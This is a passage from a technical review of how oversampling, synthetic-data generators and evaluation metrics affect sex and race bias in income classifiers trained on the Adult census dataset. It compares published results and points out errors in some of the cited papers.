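| 50% | 0.672 → 0.029 | 0.535 → 0.026 | 0.737 → 0.724 |

Each cell shows the value before and after oversampling. As more labels are wrong, women's apparent base rate falls and the method adds more synthetic women. On the full table, it would add about 4,520 if the labels were correct and about 5,790 if half of them were flipped.

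The starting gaps are larger than an ordinary model would produce. With half the labels flipped, they imply a false positive gap of 40 points, so the model must have wrongly predicted a high income for at least 40 percent of low-earning men. Logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5 makes this error far less often on Adult, so Zhou and colleagues probably used a much lower threshold.

Random errors are also the easiest kind to repair. The high-earning women who kept their correct labels resemble those who lost them, so interpolating between the correctly labeled women produces reasonable substitutes for the others. If the errors had been concentrated in a few occupations, the women who kept their labels would have represented the others poorly.

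In a related test, Zhou and colleagues deleted up to half of the high-earning women from the training data and found similar patterns. With the training data intact, their method preserved accuracy and had the least bias overall on Adult, followed by reweighing and a method that changes predictions near the threshold.

### Choosing which records to multiply

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling* (2025) separates the choice of cell sizes from the choice of starting records. Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues combined three sets of target sizes with three ways of choosing starting records: picking them at random, taking those nearest the decision boundary, or drawing them with a probability that rises towards the boundary. All nine combinations used Fair-SMOTE's procedure for generating new records but left out its deletion step.

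Their detailed results for Adult concern race. The figures are medians for logistic regression, and positive gaps mean that white people have the higher rates:

| Target sizes | Starting records | True positive gap | Average odds difference | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | None | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Expected sizes, as in reweighing | Random | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
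| Expected sizes, as in reweighing | Nearest the boundary | −0.19 | −0.12 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Expected sizes, as in reweighing | Weighted towards the boundary | −0.33 | −0.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| More non-white high earners only | Random | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| More non-white high earners only | Nearest the boundary | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| More non-white high earners only | Weighted towards the boundary | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
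| Four equal cells | Random | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Four equal cells | Nearest the boundary | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Four equal cells | Weighted towards the boundary | −0.40 | −0.31 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

When the starting records were chosen at random, oversampling to the expected sizes and oversampling to equal cell sizes both nearly closed the gaps. Accuracy stayed at 82 percent with the expected sizes. With equal cell sizes, it fell to 77 percent while balanced accuracy rose by 8 points, a trade-off predicted from the thresholds.

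Favouring records near the boundary often overcorrected. At the expected cell sizes, it turned a 13-point gap in favour of white people into a 19-point gap against them. With equal cell sizes, the weighted version produced a 40-point gap against them.

The methods can compare differently when judged only by the share of people predicted to be high earners. At the expected sizes, selecting records nearest the boundary left a difference of 3 points in that share, compared with 4 points for random selection. The rankings across all ten datasets showed the same pattern, with selection near the boundary first on the ratio of those shares and random selection first on the average odds difference.

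### Race and sex together

Chakraborty and colleagues divided Adult into eight groups by sex, race and income, then oversampled the smaller groups to match the largest. With logistic regression, the gap in true positive rate fell from 0.24 to 0.05 between the sexes and from 0.15 to 0.03 between racial groups. Accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.75.

A model can have small gaps by sex and by race but large gaps between the four groups formed by combining the two. Suppose the true positive rate is 80 percent for white men and non-white women, and 60 percent for white women and non-white men. If the groups had equal numbers of high earners, the gaps by sex and by race would both be zero. Yu and colleagues therefore compare the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

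The main difficulty is the size of the smallest cell. According to *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024), high-earning non-white women make up only 0.5 percent of Adult, fewer than 200 records. (That count must refer to a training set, because 0.5 percent of the full table would be about 240.) The largest cell, low-earning white men, has well over 14,000 records, so balancing the cells would make more than 98 percent of the records for high-earning non-white women synthetic.

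*Fair Oversampling Technique using Heterogeneous Clusters* (2023) reports a test of Fair-SMOTE on four groups, Black and white men and women, without the deletion step. The measure starts from the difference between each group's true positive rate and everyone's:

| Learner | Original data | Fair-SMOTE without deletion | Interpolation across cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.185 | 0.144 | 0.064 |
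| Support vector machine | 0.217 | 0.288 | 0.113 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.166 | 0.055 | 0.026 |

These results are much less favourable to Fair-SMOTE than those of Chakraborty and colleagues, and the support vector machine's disparity grew. The difference may come from the missing deletion step, although the ablation suggests that this step matters little once the cells are equal. It may also come from measuring four groups instead of two, or from preparing the data differently.

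The paper's explanation is overfitting. When a cell has few real records, interpolation inside it can only fill the small region that they already cover. The alternative in the last column pairs a record x with a record z from a different cell, which shares either its income class or its group. The new record is

x′ = x + λ × r × (z − x) / (distance from x to z),

where r is the distance from x to the farthest of its nearest neighbours and λ is a random weight. The new record thus lies in the direction of z but stays close to x. The method lowers λ where the neighbours of x mostly belong to the other class, to avoid placing high earners among low earners. With logistic regression, balanced accuracy was the same as with Fair-SMOTE, at 0.81. With naive Bayes it was 3 points lower.

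Adding more attributes does not always help. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested many ways of dividing image and text data into groups. Some of these groupings left models worse than no correction. Their set-up is based on a real chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help, because the model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

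In the simulated version, an irrelevant attribute matches the class in 95 percent of one group's records and 80 percent of the other's. The groups are already equal in size, so balancing them leaves the overall match at 87.5 percent. Balancing the attribute and the class together reduces it to 50 percent, which removes the misleading clue. A gap between two groups therefore doesn't prove that those are the groups to balance.

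Marital status could play a similar role in Adult, but the comparison is limited because Alloula and colleagues tested their models on data without the misleading correlation, whereas Adult's test data have the same correlations as its training data.

### Data that arrive one record at a time

*Continuous Fair SMOTE* (Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) adapts Fair-SMOTE to data streams, where a model predicts each new record's class before learning from it. The program keeps a window of recent records, divided into four cells by sex and class, and generates synthetic records for a cell when its share becomes too small. It discards old records when it detects that the data have changed, and applies the flip test to every record before training.

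They turned Adult into ten streams by shuffling its rows, and compared the program with a streaming version of plain SMOTE. Both used a decision tree that updates as records arrive:

| Measure | Streaming SMOTE | Streaming Fair-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| True positive gap | 12.2 points | 3.0 points |
| False positive gap | 22.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Statistical parity difference | 30.8 points | 20.2 points |
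| Balanced accuracy | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| Recall | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The false positive gap remained large, so low-earning men were still much more likely than low-earning women to be predicted to have a high income. Switching a person's sex changed only about 1 percent of the predictions with either method. The flip test therefore cannot have discarded many records, and most of the improvement probably came from balancing the cells.

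On KDD Census-Income, the true positive gap fell from 9.0 to 1.3 points and the false positive gap from 7.1 to 3.3. Balanced accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.1 percent. Shuffling removes any trend over time, so neither test shows how well the method would work if men's and women's incomes were changing.

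## Experiments with synthetic records from learned generators

SMOTE builds each synthetic record from a few neighbouring real ones. A learned generator instead estimates how all the columns vary together, then draws new records from that estimate. In principle, it can produce a plausible record of a high-earning woman that doesn't lie between any two real records. But in experiments on Adult, records from learned generators have had no consistent advantage over SMOTE's, and few researchers have compared them with reweighting.

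### Four kinds of generator

CTGAN is a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One turns random numbers into synthetic records, and the other classifies records as real or synthetic. The first is trained to produce records that the second classifies as real.

CART (classification and regression trees) generates synthetic records one column at a time. Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *TABFAIRGDT* and base their own method on it. The program draws the first column's value at random from the real values. For each later column, it fits a decision tree that predicts that column from the earlier ones, sends the synthetic record down the tree to a leaf, and draws a value from the real records there. If 70 percent of the real people in that leaf are managers, the synthetic person becomes a manager with probability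 0.7.

TabDDPM is a diffusion model. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* that training adds a little noise to real records at each of many steps, until only noise remains. At each step, a numeric value x becomes √(1 − β)x + √β ε, where ε is a random draw from a bell curve and β is a small number set in advance. A category stays the same with probability 1 − β and is otherwise redrawn at random. A neural network learns to reverse these steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new record.

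GReaT turns each row into text such as "age is 38, sex is female", with the columns in random order, and fine-tunes an existing language model on this text. A researcher can then supply the sex and income and use the model to complete the row.

Yang and colleagues measured how closely generated versions of Adult matched the real dataset. The average error for single columns was 0.010 for TabSyn, a diffusion model that works on a compressed form of each record, 0.025 for SMOTE, 0.037 for TabDDPM and 0.077 for GReaT. For pairs of columns, the average errors were 0.035, 0.054, 0.055 and 0.208, in the same order. On both average errors, SMOTE was closer to the real data than two of the three learned generators, TabDDPM and GReaT.

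Researchers use generators in two ways. Some keep the real records and add generated ones to the scarce cells, as SMOTE does. Others discard the real records and train the final model on a generated table designed to be fair. In the second approach, any mistake the generator makes about men or low earners also reaches the final model.

### Adding generated records to scarce cells

The broadest comparison on Adult is *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*. It covers CART, CTGAN, SMOTE-NC, TVAE and the Gaussian copula. TVAE is a neural network that compresses records and reconstructs them, and the Gaussian copula fits a distribution to each column and links the columns through their correlations. The researchers ran each method separately within each cell, then trained a gradient-boosting model without the sex column. They tested the model on real records, using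 three-fold cross-validation repeated twice. The comparison did not include reweighting.

The table gives the violation of equalized odds between men and women, measured as the sum of the absolute gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. On the original data, it was 0.122.

| Records added | SMOTE-NC | CART | CTGAN | TVAE | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women, until base rates match | 0.095 | 0.137 | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.102 |
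| Group balancing | 0.160 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.140 |
| Cell balancing | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.147 | 0.131 | 0.116 |
| Four equal cells | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.169 | 0.122 |

Adding only high-earning women worked best on average, and with that approach SMOTE-NC did better than three of the four learned generators. The improvements are small partly because the original model's true positive gap was only 6 points, compared with 24 to 32 points for the logistic regressions in earlier experiments.

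The paper's "ROC AUC" figures look like balanced accuracy. They are about 0.80 for the original data, whereas Panagiotou and colleagues report an area of 0.926 for a similar model. An area calculated from yes-or-no predictions equals the balanced accuracy, and the other columns are consistent with that reading. When CART added high-earning women, the true positive gap grew from 6 to 11 points. On that reading, the figures imply that the gap also changed direction, which the absolute values don't show, with the model finding about 72 percent of high-earning women and 61 percent of high-earning men.

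Cell balancing should raise recall, and in the same calculation it did with CART, from 66 to 74 percent. But recall fell to 59 percent with the Gaussian copula and to 61 percent with TVAE. A likely explanation is that the high earners generated by these two methods differed from real ones in ways the boosted trees could detect, so the trees learned to recognize synthetic records instead of high earners.

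For race, adding high earners to the non-white group reduced the violation from 0.092 to between 0.050 and 0.070 with all five methods. SMOTE-NC reached 0.058. For the four groups formed by sex and race, adding high earners with CART reduced the violation from 0.205 to 0.162, but making all the cells equal raised it to 0.252. Fitting CART to Adult and drawing 10,000 records took 1.3 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for CTGAN.

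Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, tested group balancing with CTGAN, GReaT and SMOTE. They used German credit records and admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, not Adult or other census data. On the credit data, they added women until the sexes were equal in number and tested random forests on 200 real people. The average of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates was 5.4 points with CTGAN, 4.5 with GReaT and 3.9 with SMOTE, against 8.4 when they deleted men at random. With so few people in the test, these differences could be due to chance. On the Berkeley data, SMOTE had much larger gaps than the other two. They saw no clear sign that the more complex generators were better than SMOTE. They did not try reweighting.

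Their experiment also shows why the test records must be real. A forest trained only on credit records generated by GReaT was 77.2 percent accurate on other generated records but 69.5 percent on real ones.

### Generated records with and without weights

Blow, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Data Augmentation via Diffusion Model to Enhance AI Fairness*, did use reweighting. They added TabDDPM records to Adult's training data without aiming at any particular cell, trained several models with and without the weights, and tested them on the 16,281 real test rows. They did not compare the results with SMOTE. The table gives the true positive gap between men and women, with positive values where men have the higher rate:

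| Records added | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, reweighted | Random forest | Random forest, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | −0.029 | 0.376 | 0.077 |
| 20,000 | 0.370 | 0.037 | 0.366 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.388 | 0.022 | 0.381 | 0.024 |
| 150,000 | 0.398 | 0.044 | 0.380 | 0.041 |

Without weights, even 150,000 generated records left the gap unchanged or slightly wider. This is expected, because a generator that reproduces Adult also reproduces its base rates. Reweighting without any generated records removed most of the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by 2 to 3 points. According to the paper's abstract, the synthetic data improved fairness, but the weights account for nearly all of the improvement.

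The extra records may have helped the reweighted forest a little. However, the test rows include only about 590 high-earning women, so the margin of error on their true positive rate alone is about 4 points.

### Replacing the data with a fair table

TABFAIRGDT changes CART at the last two columns. It generates sex after all the other attributes, so that sex has to fit them, and generates income last. For income, it looks for leaves where changing the prediction would most reduce the difference between men's and women's predicted rates of high income for the least loss of accuracy. In those leaves it changes the probability p of a high income to

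p′ = p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.3, the new probability is 0.62. At λ = 1, the setting behind the results below, the formula swaps the two probabilities and gives 0.2. (The paper's own example for λ = 1 gives 0 instead, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

Panagiotou and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model on each generated table and tested it on a third of the real data:

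| Training data for Adult | Area under ROC curve | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.926 | 0.178 |
| TABFAIRGDT | 0.906 | 0.078 |
| TabularARGN | 0.901 | 0.071 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.830 | 0.043 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.919 | 0.225 |

TabularARGN is a commercial neural network that also generates one column at a time, and TabFairGAN is an adversarial network with a penalty for unequal outcomes. Both aim at statistical parity, as TABFAIRGDT does. Fair-SMOTE balances the cells instead, and it widened the difference on Adult. It also widened the difference on KDD Census-Income, from 0.046 to 0.060, while TABFAIRGDT reduced it to 0.020. On newer census data from Utah and Alabama, both methods reduced the difference, and TABFAIRGDT reduced it more.

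Statistical parity is the only fairness measure in these results, so we can't tell from them whether the model correctly identifies the same share of high-earning men as of high-earning women. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with reweighting, which would have been the obvious choice because it too makes income independent of sex in the training data.

The other learned generators in this study also produced male "wives" and female "husbands", combinations that hardly exist in the real data. TABFAIRGDT avoided this because it generates sex to match the relationship column, and Fair-SMOTE avoided it because it interpolates among people of one sex. These combinations may improve a fairness score, because they make it harder for the final model to infer sex.

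### Diffusion models that control sex

FairTabDDPM, the method of Yang and colleagues, generates records with a specified income, sex and race. It draws these values separately, keeping income in its original proportions and making every sex and race category equally likely. If the generated records match the specified values, men and women have the same base rate.

Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, control only the sex recorded in the synthetic records. Their first network compresses records into a limited set of codes and reconstructs them. A diffusion model then refines the reconstruction for a sex chosen at random with equal probability. They tested models on real data and compared them with published figures for other methods, including SMOTE but not reweighting. Those figures came from experiments that split the data differently.

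In the table, the parity ratio is the lower of the two sexes' rates of predicted high income divided by the higher. The odds ratio is the smaller of two such ratios, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates. A value of 1 on either measure means equality.

| Training data for Adult | Parity ratio | Odds ratio | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.309 | 0.193 | 0.928 |
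| SMOTE | 0.321 | 0.254 | 0.914 |
| TabDDPM | 0.261 | 0.156 | 0.907 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.554 | 0.697 | 0.881 |
| FairTabDDPM | 0.543 | 0.156 | 0.893 |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.533 | 0.594 | 0.826 |

FairDiffuseVQVAE was worse than TabFairGAN on all three measures. Its results varied widely across three random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.14 for the parity ratio and 0.19 for the odds ratio. Nagesh and colleagues claim average improvements of 47 and 100 percent over FairTabDDPM across three datasets. But five of the six fairness figures they list for FairTabDDPM are identical to TabDDPM's, probably because of a copying error, so these percentages are unreliable.

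They also wrongly state that drawing equal numbers of men and women guarantees statistical parity. This is only group balancing, which leaves the base rates of men and women as far apart as before. The higher ratios probably arise because the generator reproduces the link between sex and income poorly, which would also help explain the 10-point drop in the area under the curve.

TabFairGAN did well here, but its results differ greatly between studies. In *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, a model trained on TabFairGAN's synthetic version of Adult was 54 percent accurate, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone.

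### What a generator can learn from 1,769 women

Setting aside a third of the data for testing leaves about 1,180 of Adult's 1,769 high-earning women for training. A generator may copy these women's records, or smooth over their differences and produce women who look like typical high earners, most of whom are men. Copies do little harm because they act much like extra weight on real records. Smoothed records are worse because the model learns from combinations of attributes that real high-earning women rarely have.

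In *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) counted a generated record as memorized if its nearest training record was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They trained TabSyn on random samples of 0.1 to 100 percent of the rows in Adult and three other datasets. Memorization was higher at 0.1 percent than with the full data on all four datasets, and on some it was already noticeably higher at 10 percent. High-earning women are 3.6 percent of Adult, so a generator trained only on their records could have the same problem.

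The most direct evidence on quality by group comes from newer census data. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, used nearly 490,000 records of white and Black people from five American states. Their generators represent a table as a graph of dependencies between columns. For each group they compared real and generated data on every pair of columns, using total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 the worst possible. These are the results for AIM, one of the better generators, without added privacy noise:

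| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| One for each group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The generated data were more than three times as far from the real data for Black people as for white people, although each Black group had roughly 20,000 records, far more than Adult has for high-earning women. The distance differed little between men and women, who were about equally numerous. Fitting a separate generator to each group removed most of the disparity. Part of the remaining disparity would occur even with a perfect generator, because small samples match each other less closely than large ones.

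A closer match to the real data did not always produce a better classifier. Andrey and colleagues also trained income models on the generated data and tested them on real records. With MST, a simpler generator, fitting each group separately reduced the distance for Black men from 16.0 to 6.9. But their loss in area under the ROC curve, compared with training on real data, rose from 8 to 16 points. The separate generators may have missed relationships that help predict income and that can be learned from the larger pooled dataset.

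Differentially private generators add random noise to limit each person's influence on the output. This noise obscures the patterns of small groups more than those of large ones, which can make small groups even harder to learn. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) reports larger or more variable accuracy losses for under-represented subgroups with such generators. PrivBayes made group sizes more even, while PATE-GAN made them less even.

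Language models can also write table rows from a few examples in a prompt, without further training. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025), researchers deliberately biased those examples. In the worst cases on Adult and COMPAS, this changed the final classifier's statistical parity difference by more than 30 points. Many of the affected classifiers had F1 scores as high as they did without the bias.

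Training several generators and combining their results can reduce errors. In *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023), the researchers expected generators to be least accurate where records are few. When they combined 20 generated datasets, the resulting models were consistently more accurate on minority groups than a model trained on the real data. However, accuracy on Adult is a poor guide to errors about high-earning women.

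## What an overall F1 score hides

People who rebalance the Adult dataset often judge the result by one F1 score for men and women together. A model that misses most of the high-earning women can get the same score as one that finds equal shares of high-earning men and women.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models classify everyone in the full Adult table. The cell sizes below are real, but the error rates are invented. Both models wrongly predict a high income for 15 percent of low-earning men and 3 percent of low-earning women, and they differ only in recall:

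| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, men | 75% | 69% |
| Recall, women | 35% | 69% |
| High-earning men found | 7,439 of 9,918 | 6,843 of 9,918 |
| High-earning women found | 619 of 1,769 | 1,221 of 1,769 |
| All high earners found | 8,058 | 8,064 |
| False positives | 3,842 | 3,842 |
| F1 score, everyone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 40 points | 0 points |

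F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it depends only on the total numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The first model finds about 600 more high-earning men than the second and about 600 fewer high-earning women, which leaves these totals almost unchanged. Women are 15 percent of high earners, so one percentage point of recall is 99 people among men and 18 among women, and a 6-point gain for men offsets a 34-point loss for women.

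With the same false positive rates, a model would also have an F1 of 0.68 if it found 81 percent of high-earning men and no high-earning women, or 63 percent of the men and all of the women. A model with an F1 of 0.68 could therefore have any recall for women from 0 to 100 percent.

A large drop in recall for women barely changes the overall F1 score, even without an offsetting gain for men. If the second model's recall for women fell from 69 to 35 percent and nothing else changed, its overall F1 would fall from 0.68 to 0.65. The same fall in men's recall would lower it to 0.46.

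Accuracy and balanced accuracy also hide differences between the sexes. Both models have an accuracy of 85 percent and a balanced accuracy of 0.79. The total number of false positives can hide a gap too, since a false positive rate of 10.3 percent for both sexes would produce the same 3,842 false positives.

### F1 for men and women separately

Calculating F1 for each sex would distinguish these two models. The first has an F1 of 0.72 for men and 0.44 for women, and the second has 0.68 and 0.71. But F1 can also differ between groups when their error rates are the same. If a model has a recall of 69 percent and a false positive rate of 15 percent for both sexes, its F1 is 0.68 for men and 0.47 for women.

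The reason is the base rate. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes F1 in terms of error rates and the share of positives. An equivalent form is

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR × L),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and L is the number of low earners for every high earner. In Adult, L is 2.29 for men and 8.15 for women. The same false positive rate therefore produces many more false positives per high earner among women, and precision is 67 percent for men but 36 percent for women.

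In a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate, all models with the same F1 lie on a straight line. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) shows that the line's slope depends on the share of positives. If the false positive rate rises by one point, keeping F1 at 0.68 requires the true positive rate to rise by 1.2 points among men and 4.2 points among women.

Comparing F1 by group can mislead because very different models can have similar scores. The first model misses 65 percent of high-earning women and the model with equal error rates misses 31 percent, but women's F1 is 0.44 in the first and 0.47 in the other.

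The other arises when researchers try to make men's and women's F1 scores equal. If recall is 69 percent for both sexes and men's false positive rate is 15 percent, women's false positive rate would have to fall to 4.2 percent for the scores to match. Low-earning men would then be 3.56 times as likely as low-earning women to receive a loan by mistake. That factor is the ratio of men's odds of a high income to women's.

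*Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) recommends comparing groups by true and false positive rates. It argues that differences in precision partly reflect the correlation between group and label rather than the model's errors.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a set of statistical tools for comparing a model's performance across groups, give the same warning about F1. Their software includes a rescaled precision, called precision gain, that takes the base rate into account:

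precision gain = (precision − base rate) / ((1 − base rate) × precision).

In the example with equal error rates, it is 0.78 for both sexes, as it should be. But the matching formula for recall gives 0.80 for men and 0.94 for women, even though their recall is the same. The plain true and false positive rates are easier to interpret.

### F1 in published results

Chakraborty and colleagues report an F1 of 0.64 for logistic regression with plain SMOTE and 0.62 with Fair-SMOTE, which balances the four cells. The gap in true positive rate between men and women was 37 points with plain SMOTE and 2 points with Fair-SMOTE. Someone choosing by F1 would pick plain SMOTE despite its larger gap.

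The printed F1 for plain SMOTE is probably wrong. It is 6 points higher than the 0.58 given by the method's precision of 0.49 and recall of 0.70. Each figure is a median over ten runs, so small mismatches are normal, but this one is large. The printed recall and false positive rate imply a precision of 0.48, close to the printed 0.49, so the error is more likely in the F1. Fair-SMOTE's precision of 0.51 and recall of 0.71 give an F1 of 0.59, so the correction puts Fair-SMOTE ahead of plain SMOTE, though their scores remain almost equal.

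For the support vector machine, the printed F1 scores do match the precision and recall. Plain SMOTE had an F1 of 0.62 and a reported gap of 52 points, while Fair-SMOTE had an F1 of 0.60 and a reported gap of 2 points. The 52-point gap is less certain because the fairness figures for this model contradict one another, as described earlier.

Chakraborty and colleagues also present Fair-SMOTE's higher F1 as evidence that fairness need not reduce performance. With logistic regression, F1 rose from 0.54 on the original data to 0.62 with Fair-SMOTE. But random undersampling, which ignores sex, raised it to 0.59. Most of the increase therefore comes from finding more high earners, regardless of sex.

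### Selecting models by precision and recall

Researchers also use such scores to choose among many candidate models. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this use of the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. They found 424 papers that called it better than the area under the ROC curve when positives are rare, 167 of them without a citation.

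McDermott and colleagues defined a mistake as a low earner ranked immediately above a high earner. Correcting any one mistake raises the area under the ROC curve by the same amount, but it raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the two people have high scores. In a group with a low base rate, few people have high scores. McDermott and colleagues proved that if the model is calibrated for that group and the group's base rate is close enough to zero, the correction that most increases the area under the precision-recall curve will almost certainly involve two people from the other group.

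One simulation used two groups, with base rates of 5 and 1 percent, and repeatedly applied the best of 15 random changes to a model's ranking. Choosing the change by the area under the ROC curve improved the ranking in both groups. Choosing by the area under the precision-recall curve improved it in the group with the 5 percent base rate but made it worse in the other.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The experiments compared groups by sex and by race, using gradient-boosting models trained on Adult and three other datasets. Results were mixed where base rates were close. Across the eight comparisons, the bias towards the group with more positives grew with the difference in base rates (rank correlation 0.905).

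F1 at a fixed threshold doesn't have this extra weighting. Finding one more high earner raises it by the same amount whether that person is a man or a woman, so men dominate the score only because there are more of them.

### When high earners are scarce

If a single score for everyone is inadequate, researchers have to compare the groups directly, but those comparisons can be unreliable too. Brzezinski and colleagues studied how six fairness measures behave when one class or group is small. They listed all 553,270,671 ways of dividing 56 people among the eight entries of two confusion matrices, one for each group. They treated every way as equally likely and counted how often each measure took each value.

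The equal opportunity difference was unreliable when there were few high earners. Suppose each group has only one, whom the model either finds or misses. The difference can then be only −100, 0 or 100 percentage points, and it is zero in two of the four possible cases. The model is therefore much more likely to appear perfectly fair by chance than it would be in a larger sample. If a group has no high earners, the difference is undefined. The gap in false positive rates has the same problem when there are few low earners.

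Gaps in precision were the least stable, and their distribution was no longer symmetric around zero when one group was much larger than the other. Gaps in accuracy and in the share of people predicted positive were the most stable.

Brzezinski and colleagues checked these patterns on Adult. They drew subsets of 1,100 people and varied the share of high earners from 1 to 99 percent, with equal numbers of men and women in each class. (The paper's worked example mistakenly describes varying the share of women instead.) They trained six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network, on two thirds of each subset and tested them on the rest. They repeated this 50 times.

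When high earners were scarce, the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap in recall between men and women, varied widely between repetitions. With 1 percent high earners, a test set contains only about four of them. If two are men and two are women, recall for each sex can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The models also found few high earners of either sex. Random forests found 3 percent of high earners when that group made up 1 percent of the data, and 30 percent when it made up 10 percent. An average gap near zero may therefore mean only that a model misses most high earners of both sexes. Varying the share of women from 1 to 99 percent had much less effect on any of the measures.

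Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that gaps in accuracy and in predicted shares are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. But a reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. The first invented model is 82 percent accurate for men and 90 percent for women, a gap of 8 points. The second is 80 percent accurate for men and 94 percent for women, a gap of 14 points. The first model is therefore fairer by the accuracy gap, even though it misses 65 percent of high-earning women.

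The instability also matters less at Adult's full size. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often measures are undefined or exactly zero, and that real classifiers do not produce all confusion matrices equally often. A test set made from a third of Adult contains enough high-earning women to estimate their recall to within about 4 points. It contains about 80 high-earning non-white women, so the margin for them is about 10 points.

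### Whether equal performance means fairness

Even a precisely measured gap does not prove that a model is unfair. In the bell-curve population described earlier, for example, the sexes differ only in their base rates. A model without a sex column would find 66 percent of the high earners of each sex. Adding the column would reduce the error rate from 14.2 to 14.0 percent for men and from 8.8 to 7.5 percent for women, but recall would rise to 72 percent for men and fall to 48 percent for women, a 24-point gap.

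Different base rates also limit which kinds of equality can coexist. For any group,

false positive rate = odds of being positive × recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

If recall and precision are the same for men and women in Adult, men's false positive rate must be 3.56 times women's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the conflict with a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, whose error rates differ at every threshold.

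*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls the underlying problem infra-marginality. The choice of threshold mainly affects people close to it, but error rates also count people far from it. If a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women are far above the threshold, men's recall will be higher even when the model treats men and women near the threshold identically.

Sutariya and Petersen observed something similar in a model that reads chest X-rays. Among people whose X-rays showed a disease, the share the model wrongly classified as having no finding differed between racial groups. The area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly between the groups. The curves for white and Black patients were similar, but the shared threshold fell at different points on them.

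Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, asked when the best possible model would perform equally well for every group. They considered several ways groups can differ, such as in their attributes, their base rates, or the outcomes of people with the same attributes. In each case, the best possible model could still perform unequally across groups on at least one measure.

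Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison. For women in Adult, one would calculate the model's performance on everyone, giving more weight to people whose attributes are common among women, and compare the result with its performance on women alone. If the two match, differences in attributes explain the original gap. The researchers tried this on newer census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Attributes explained more of the differences in performance for predicting incomes above $50,000, as in Adult, than for predicting who has public health insurance.

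The method has two weaknesses that matter for Adult. Pfohl and colleagues point out that a model that fits the data badly can pass the test. They also show that controlling for attributes that reveal a person's group explains away any gap. In Adult, the values "husband" and "wife" reveal a married person's sex almost perfectly. A researcher would have to decide which attributes are legitimate reasons for a difference, since this can't be determined from the data.

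Philosophers have debated whether any such measure can define fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists eleven proposed criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration within each group, is necessary for a fair prediction. In a simplified version of its coin-flip example, half the people in one room hold coins that land heads 90 percent of the time, and the other half hold coins that land heads 10 percent of the time. In another room, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. The best prediction for each coin is its more likely side. Heads come up half the time in both rooms, but these predictions identify 90 percent of heads in the first room and 60 percent in the second. Nobody in the second room has been treated unfairly, since their coins are harder to predict.

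Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that a gap is evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of that evidence depends on what else one knows about the system and its use. This view suits the Adult experiments better than defining fairness as equal error rates. If someone could choose either of the two invented models, the first one's 40-point gap would be strong evidence against using it, because the second finds as many high earners with the same number of false positives. A gap is harder to judge when closing it requires many more wrong predictions.

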